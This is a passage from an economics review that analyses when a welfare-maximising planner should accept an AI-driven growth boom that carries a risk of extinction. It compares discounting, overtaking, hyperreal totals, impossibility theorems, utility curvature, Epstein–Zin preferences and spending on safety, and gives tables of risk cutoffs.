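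Ord's method keeps a list of the running totals, one for each year, and treats the list as a number. If flow utility is 1 every year, the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls this infinite number ω (omega). A flow utility of 2 gives the list 2, 4, 6 and so on, which is 2ω. If the first year is worth nothing and every later year is worth 1, the list is 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is ω − 1. Arithmetic works entry by entry, so half of 2ω is ω and the difference between ω and ω − 1 is exactly 1.

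With integrals in place of yearly sums, the benchmark totals are as follows, leaving out infinitely small amounts:

| Case | Total without AI | Total with AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, discount rate 2% | 400 | 133 + 66.7e^(0.03ω) | infinitely close to 100% |
| γ = 1, no discounting | 6ω + 0.01ω² | 6ω + 0.05ω² | infinitely close to 80% |
| γ = 2, no discounting | 7ω − 50 | 7ω − 10 | infinitely close to 0 |

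Applying the steady-growth formula to an infinite sum also gives 133, the figure in the first row. That result is misleading because the formula gives the finite part correctly but omits the term that makes the total infinite.

Ord needs a rule for comparing two lists when one is larger at some dates and smaller at others. The list that is ahead on a "large" set of dates represents the larger number. A set that leaves out only finitely many dates is always large. Whenever the dates are divided into two groups, such as odd and even years, exactly one group must count as large. These choices must also be consistent. For example, the dates shared by two large sets must form a large set. Mathematicians call a complete collection of such choices a free ultrafilter. Many free ultrafilters exist, and each produces its own version of the hyperreal numbers.

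Future A has a larger total than future B under every ultrafilter exactly when A overtakes B. If A overtakes B, A is ahead at all but finitely many dates, and those dates form a large set under every ultrafilter. If A does not overtake B, A is level or behind at infinitely many dates, and those dates form a large set under some ultrafilter. For the futures with alternating good years, A is better by 1 if the set of odd years is large, and B is better by 1 if the set of even years is. Ord treats a ranking as settled only when it holds under every ultrafilter.

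Since the rankings are the same, Ord recommends overtaking to anyone who wants only to rank futures that involve no uncertainty. Hyperreal totals are more useful for gambles, because a planner can multiply them by probabilities. A 50% chance of ω is worth ω/2, which is less than ω. The extinction cutoff is then one minus the ratio of the totals, as it is when the totals are finite.

The results for gambles are less settled than those for futures known with certainty. In the St Petersburg gamble, where every prize is a power of 2, adding up the contributions toss by toss gives an expected value of ω. Adding them up by prize size instead, counting through every whole number, gives roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω, because most whole numbers are not prizes and contribute nothing. This value is smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. Ord suggests arranging the outcomes from worst to best and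 adding them up by probability, but only as a promising direction.

Using hyperreal totals also doesn't make the planner less reckless. In the first row of the table, only an infinitely small chance of survival would make AI unacceptable. Ord calls this kind of verdict fanaticism, and doubts that the solution is to change how people value infinite outcomes. His best guess is that morality doesn't always require people to choose the better option. A planner could then decline a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite future while agreeing that it has the higher expected value.

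### Futures that the criterion cannot rank

In *Sustainable Development* (2013), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky objects that overtaking and Ramsey's criterion are "seriously incomplete" because they fail to rank many reasonable paths. The alternating good years are one example, and a gamble on AI can produce another.

Suppose flow utility stays at 6 forever without AI, and the planner doesn't discount. With AI, it alternates between eras at 6 and eras at 12, and each era ends ten times as far from today as the one before. At the end of a good era, average utility so far is about 11.5, and the cutoff at that date is 48%. At the end of a poor era, the average is about 6.5 and the cutoff is 8%. The averages keep returning to these two values, so the ratio of running totals never converges. The planner accepts any risk below 8%, rejects any risk above 48%, and can't decide on the risks in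 between.

The AI models avoid this because they assume smooth growth. If each future grows at a steady rate, the ratio of their running totals always approaches a limit or grows without bound. Modellers assume smooth growth for convenience, but real economies have booms and collapses. A planner who expected these to get longer as the economy grew could not assume that a single cutoff exists.

### The order of counting

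Overtaking adds up well-being by date, so the ranking can change if the planner counts in another order. Rearranging a finite number of years does not affect the running total after the last of them, but rearranging infinitely many can. A future with the flow utilities 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has a total of about ω/2. Because it contains infinitely many ones and zeros, the same values can be reordered as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, which gives a total of about 2ω/3.

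No sensible rule can treat every rearrangement of an infinite future as equally good. Suppose welfare across generations runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the first generation's welfare is raised from 0 to 1. The new future is better for one generation and worse for none. But both futures contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. A rule that ignored every rearrangement would therefore rank them as equally good, despite the improvement.

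Time provides a natural order, which is a reasonable defence of counting by date, but other orders are possible. In the discussion of *Robust longterm comparisons*, Ord describes two futures in which the same people eventually live, but one always has half as many people alive at a time as the other. That future is half as good when counted by date, but the two are equal when counted person by person.

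A 1979 proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson presents the same choice. He suggested that a civilisation with limited energy could still experience infinitely many years if it hibernated for longer and longer periods between them. Its future is as good as one without hibernation if the planner counts years of experience, but Ord estimates its total by calendar year at around the logarithm of ω, far less than ω. A planner comparing this future with continuous life on Earth would have to decide which count matters.

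### The impossibility theorems

Most economists who reject discounting would want a better rule for comparing futures to meet three conditions. It should be complete and consistent, so that it ranks any two futures or treats them as equal, and never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. It should be impartial, so that swapping the well-being of two generations makes no difference. It should also be sensitive to gains, so that a future is better if some generations are better off and none are worse off.

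Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no formula can meet the last two conditions by assigning an ordinary number to each future. But a rule can rank futures without assigning numbers, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that a ranking that meets all three conditions exists. He began with an incomplete ranking, in which A beats B if reordering finitely many of A's generations can make every generation at least as well off as its counterpart in B and at least one better off. He then extended the ranking to every remaining pair using the Axiom of Choice, an axiom of set theory that lets mathematicians assume infinitely many choices have been made at once, without any rule for making them.

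Zame proved that the axioms sufficient for almost all of economics, which are the usual axioms of set theory and a weaker form of the axiom of choice that allows a sequence of choices one after another, cannot prove that a complete and impartial ranking exists. Nobody can write down an explicit ranking and prove that it has the required properties, either. The only sensitivity to gains that the proof requires is that a future is better if every generation is better off. The proof also applies when flow utility lies between 0 and 1, so bounding utility does not avoid the problem.

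Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result for futures in which every year is worth either 0 or 1. The proof starts from an endless list of dates. One future has years worth 1 from the first date to the second, from the third to the fourth and so on, while another has them in the periods between. Removing the first date from the list swaps the two futures, except over one finite stretch. The order in which a complete ranking places the two futures must therefore be reversed for some shorter version of the list. Lauwers shows that this reversal would have to occur for every possible list, and that although such a ranking exists, nobody can construct one explicitly.

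The theorems are consistent with an impartial ranking that compares every pair of futures and has almost no ties. Zame had also claimed that every impartial ranking leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked, but Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this with an example of such a ranking in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*. Their example also relies on the Axiom of Choice, and they confirm that Zame's other theorems are correct.

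Ord's hyperreal totals fit the same pattern. Accepting only the rankings on which every ultrafilter agrees gives a planner an explicit rule, but it leaves some pairs of futures unranked. The planner could rank every pair by picking one ultrafilter, though nobody can fully specify which ultrafilter that is. Ord regards the unranked pairs as tolerable and hopes that averaging over all ultrafilters might rank some of them. In the example of alternating good years, a simple average of the two possible differences between the futures, 1 and −1, would make them equally good.

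Discounting is another solution when utility is bounded, because it makes the sum finite for every future. The resulting ranking is complete and explicit, but it is not impartial between generations. Ord thinks that planners should not adopt discounting or bounded utility merely to avoid infinite totals. He also objects that a ceiling on utility distorts choices even when nothing infinite is at stake.

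The planner does not need a complete ranking to decide about AI. The theorems concern rules that must handle every conceivable sequence of good and bad years, while the models compare two paths of steady growth. Overtaking ranks those paths explicitly and without the Axiom of Choice. The larger difficulty is that the recommendation depends heavily on curvature. Without discounting, the planner accepts almost any risk when curvature is 0.5 and none when it is 2.

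## Does the method or do the parameter values decide the answer?

The choice of method affects the answer a great deal when the curvature of utility is 0.5 and very little when it is 2. The table compares the extinction cutoffs for the benchmark economy. Unless otherwise noted, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% forever and the discount rate is 2%.

| Method | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
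| Endless discounted sum | any risk below 100% | 36% | 4.9% |
| Count only 50 years | 43% | 21% | 6.2% |
| Count only 100 years | 79% | 29% | 5.5% |
| 10% growth for 50 years, then 2% | 70% | 27% | 4.9% |
| No gain beyond 100 times today's consumption | 51% | 22% | 4.8% |
| Background hazard of 4% a year | 60% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Overtaking, 2% discount rate | any risk below 100% | 36% | 4.9% |
| Overtaking, no discounting | any risk below 100% | 80% | 0 |

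Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 65%. With a curvature of 0.5, the planner adopts AI under five of the eight methods and refuses under the other three. With a curvature of 2, the planner refuses under all eight, even if the risk is 10%.

The last two rows use the same rule with different discount rates, so the difference between their cutoffs, 80% and 0, comes from the choice of discount rate. If the planner discounts at 2% and the curvature is 2, every method gives a cutoff between 4.8% and 6.2%.

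Changing the curvature affects the cutoff more than changing the method does at a curvature of 1 or 2. If the planner counts only 50 years, raising the curvature from 0.5 to 2 lowers the cutoff from 43% to 6.2%, even though every total in that row is finite.

The method can matter even when the sum is finite. With a curvature of 0.9, the endless sum is finite and the cutoff is 56%, but the cutoff falls to 24% if the planner counts only 50 years and 37% if the planner counts 100. The weighted consumption term shrinks by only 1% a year with AI, so much of the benefit comes after any final date a modeller is likely to choose. With a curvature of 2, most of the benefit comes in the first 50 years.

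### Changing one number at a time

The next table keeps the method fixed and changes one parameter at a time. The column for a curvature of 0.5 counts only 50 years. Without a final date, a planner with this curvature would accept any risk below 100% in every row except the one with a 1% discount rate, where both sums are infinite.

| Change to the benchmark | γ = 0.5, 50 years | γ = 1, endless | γ = 2, endless |
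|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 4.9% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 46% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 33% | 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% growth with AI | 98% | 67% | 6.3% |
| Year of life worth 4 years of consumption | 52% | 44% | 6.9% |
| Year of life worth 10 years of consumption | 32% | 27% | 3.1% |
| No growth without AI | 47% | 45% | 12% |

With a curvature of 2, reasonable changes to the discount rate, the growth rate with AI or the value of life leave the cutoff between 3% and 7%. If all three change together, the cutoff ranges from 2.2% for the most cautious combination in the table to 12% for the least cautious.

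The assumption about growth without AI has a larger effect. If consumption would otherwise stagnate, the cutoff more than doubles, because AI is then the only way to get richer. Even when curvature stays above 1, the cutoff falls from 10% at a curvature of 1.5 to 1.9% at 3, a wider range than any single change in the last column produces. Jones's assumption that AI also halves mortality has a larger effect still, raising the cutoff to 29% at a curvature of 2.

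The cutoffs in the column for a curvature of 0.5 are much less stable. Tripling growth with AI raises the cutoff from 43% to 98%, and moving the final date from 50 to 100 years raises it from 43% to 79%. These are the two largest changes in the column. A planner with this curvature could settle every other parameter and still be unable to decide without choosing a final date.

### What curvature does in the standard function

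The parameter γ determines whether the method matters, so it is misleading to treat the method and the parameters as alternatives. In the standard utility function, γ sets people's attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption. It also determines the ceiling on flow utility and whether the welfare sum converges.

The capped square root helps separate these effects because it keeps the ceiling but removes the high curvature. With a ceiling of 7, its cutoff was 3.6%, close to the 4.9% for a curvature of 2. The opposite test, which keeps a curvature of 2 over time and removes the ceiling, requires a more flexible kind of utility.

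Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin (1989) and Philippe Weil (1990), use one number for people's dislike of uneven consumption over time and another for their dislike of risk. Growiec and Prettner recommend them as a more general basis for future work, because the standard function ties the two together. Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, apply them to health and longevity. They find that the model can give plausible values of life even when people are reluctant to shift consumption over time.

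In a simple version of the benchmark, the planner first converts each future into the constant level of consumption that would be equally good. With a curvature of 2 over time, that level is 1 + g/ρ times today's consumption, where g is the growth rate. If ρ is 2%, growth of 2% is as good as constant consumption at twice today's level, and growth of 10% is as good as constant consumption at six times today's level.

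The planner then raises this level to a power and multiplies it by the chance of survival. A power of 1/6 matches the benchmark value of life, since people would give up about 6% of their consumption to avoid a 1% risk of death. The cutoff solves

(1 − δ*) × 6^(1/6) = 2^(1/6),

which gives δ* = 17%. The table compares this planner with one who has the standard function.

| Growth with AI | Standard function, γ = 2 | Same curvature over time, no ceiling |
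|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 17% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 100% | 6.9% | 42% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | any risk below 100% |

The standard planner is cautious about very fast growth because the standard function has a ceiling. Under that function, a year of life becomes worth more and more years of consumption as people get richer. In the flexible version, it is always worth 6 years of consumption, so further growth is always worth some extra risk. Convergence cannot explain the difference, because the welfare sum is finite at every growth rate in both columns.

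Curvature over time separately affects the cutoff when growth is slower. If the flexible planner had a curvature of 1 over time instead of 2, the cutoff at 10% growth would be 49% instead of 17%. A planner with higher curvature dislikes uneven consumption more, and so sees less benefit in making already rich generations richer.

The flexible version also has a dividing line at 1, but it applies to risk aversion. The power of 1/6 corresponds to a risk aversion of 5/6, which is below the line. At a risk aversion of 1 or more, extinction becomes infinitely bad and the planner refuses any chance of it. An earlier version of Cordoba and Ripoll's work therefore keeps both risk aversion and people's willingness to shift consumption over time below 1.

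These preferences have another drawback. LeGrand, in *Risk Aversion and Life-Cycle Savings*, notes that they are not monotone, which means that a person may choose one gamble over another that gives a better chance of reaching every level of well-being. So-called risk-sensitive preferences avoid this. They replace the total W with

(1 − e^(−kW))/k,

where a larger k means more aversion to risk. This expression never exceeds 1/k, so it puts a ceiling on the whole total, while flow utility can still rise without limit.

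With a ceiling k on total welfare, the benchmark with a curvature of 0.5 has a cutoff below 100% even though the sum with AI is infinite. If flow utility is adjusted so that a year of life is still worth 6 years of consumption, the cutoff is 51% with a ceiling of 500, 30% with a ceiling of 250 and 9% with a ceiling of 100. The planner has to choose k, and the cutoff depends largely on that choice. At a discount rate of 1%, total welfare is infinite with or without AI, so both totals reach the ceiling and the planner refuses AI at any risk above zero.

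Flexible preferences may also make it unclear again whether utility is well defined. They are recursive, so utility today depends on consumption today and on the utility expected tomorrow. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) examines when such a definition has a solution and when that solution is unique. In an economy with rare disasters and a unit elasticity of substitution over time, which corresponds to a curvature of 1, two different utility functions satisfy the same definition.

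### A planner who can pay for safety

So far, the planner could only adopt or refuse AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study a planner who can spend money on safety as technology advances. They show that the ceiling matters even when the welfare sum is finite.

In their model, better technology makes people richer but also makes extinction more likely. The economy could consume an amount A, which grows at a rate g. The planner lets people consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly hazard is

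constant × A^α × x^β,

where β is greater than both α and 1. Because β is greater than α, the world becomes safer if people keep consumption fixed and use all further growth for safety.

When γ is below 1, Trammell and Aschenbrenner require a minimum discount rate so that a best plan exists:

ρ > (1 − γ) × g(β − α)/β.

The last part, g(β − α)/β, is the long-run growth rate of consumption in this case, so this is the convergence condition again. Consumption grows more slowly than technology because the planner spends a rising share of output on safety. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so consumption would grow half as fast as technology. At a discount rate of 2% and a curvature of 0.5, spending on safety would raise the limit on technology growth to 8% a year, from 4% if people consumed everything.

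This condition makes the planner's problem solvable, but it does not ensure that humanity survives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level, so extinction is certain eventually. If γ equals 1 (log utility), the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent extinction. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, so the cumulative hazard over all time is finite.

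The reason lies in how the planner balances consumption against safety. Once the planner starts paying for safety, the best hazard is

hazard = C^(1−γ) / (β × value of the future),

where C is consumption. The numerator is the utility gained from a given percentage rise in consumption. As people get richer, the value of the future rises roughly in proportion to flow utility. Each doubling of flow utility therefore adds roughly the same amount of cumulative risk. If utility can double forever, extinction is certain, but a ceiling allows only a limited number of doublings.

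With the simulation's other values, each doubling eventually carries about a 50% chance of extinction, both at a curvature of 0.5 and with log utility. At 0.5, a doubling takes about 139 years. With log utility, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, which delays extinction but does not prevent it.

The simulation uses a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and technology growth of 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% today. It rises for about another 25 years, until safety is worth paying for, and then declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries get richer. Humanity's chance of surviving forever in the simulation is about 65%.

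### If standing still is dangerous

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that much of this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further progress can reduce the risk by producing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. In that case, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

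The benchmark results depend on the assumption that humanity is certain to survive if the planner refuses AI. If humanity instead faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction without AI, and an AI that doesn't kill everyone at the start removes that risk, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. The answer reverses if the planner doesn't discount. Under the overtaking criterion, the cutoff was 0 when refusing AI was safe, but now the planner accepts any risk below 100%, because humanity has a chance of surviving forever only with AI.

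AI might also increase the other dangers. Growiec and Prettner point out that it could design vaccines and help with disarmament, but could also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier. If AI doubled the 0.1% hazard instead of removing it, the cutoff at a 2% discount rate would fall to 0.3%. AI's effect on other risks can therefore matter more than whether it brings growth of 10% or 30%.

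Whether faster progress is safer also depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of living with a given technology, from step hazard, the danger of developing a more advanced one. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Slower progress through the same steps adds time under the state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

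Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find that permanent stagnation is safest when all the danger comes from developing technology, but makes eventual extinction certain when the danger comes from existing technology. A passage from their later version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, considers both kinds of danger together. Growth can then be too fast, but the safest rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

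Their argument concerns progress across all technologies at once, so it does not imply that developing AI faster while safety research continues at the same pace would reduce risk. Their more optimistic results also assume that governments respond to danger as a good planner would. Even then, the gains may be small, since in their simulation a ten-year jump in technological progress raises humanity's chance of surviving forever by only about 0.7 percentage points.

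### A planner who is unsure which function is right

Growiec and Prettner write that nobody knows the true form of the utility function. A planner could give each candidate function a probability and average the results, but would first need to put the functions on a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change how it ranks the options, but it gives that function ten times the influence in the average.

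Suppose the planner thinks log utility and a curvature of 2 are equally likely. Used alone, log utility gives a cutoff of 36% and a curvature of 2 gives a cutoff of 4.9%, regardless of how either function is scaled. The benchmark functions are scaled so that an extra unit of consumption is worth the same under both at today's consumption, but the planner could equate those values at a different consumption level.

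| Level at which an extra unit is worth the same under both functions | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| One tenth of today's consumption | 35% |
| Today's consumption | 24% |
| 10 times today's consumption | 9% |
| 100 times today's consumption | 5% |

People in a poorer or richer age would get a different answer by matching the functions at their own consumption level, though today's level may seem the natural choice to us. No evidence about people's choices can show how to scale the functions, because rescaling a function doesn't change the choices it predicts. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

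Even with an agreed scale, an unbounded function can still dominate the average when the planner considers it very unlikely. Suppose the planner uses the benchmark scale and gives a 99% probability to a curvature of 2 and 1% to a curvature of 0.5. AI brings 10% growth for a limited time, and then growth returns to 2%.

| Length of the fast growth | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 7% |
| 100 years | 17% |
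| 200 years | 77% |
| 300 years | 98.5% |
| forever | any risk below 100% |

If fast growth lasts 50 years, averaging over the utility functions gives nearly the same answer as using the more likely one alone. If it lasts 300 years, the planner acts almost as if the unlikely function were certain. If it never ends, expected total welfare is infinite, as it was for the planner who was only 99% sure that utility has a ceiling.

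The planner can prevent this by giving every function the same range, with extinction at 0 and the best possible outcome at 1. The cutoff is then the average of the cutoffs for each function, weighted by the probability of that function. If the planner puts 99% probability on a curvature of 2 and 1% on a curvature of 0.5, the cutoff is 5.8%, even if fast growth lasts forever.

But this scale depends on which outcomes are possible. With equal probabilities on log utility and a curvature of 2, the cutoff for an AI that brings 10% growth is 21%. If the planner could also choose a second AI that would bring 30% growth but has a 99% chance of killing everyone, the cutoff for the first AI would fall to 16%. The planner would never choose the second AI, but its best outcome stretches both scales.
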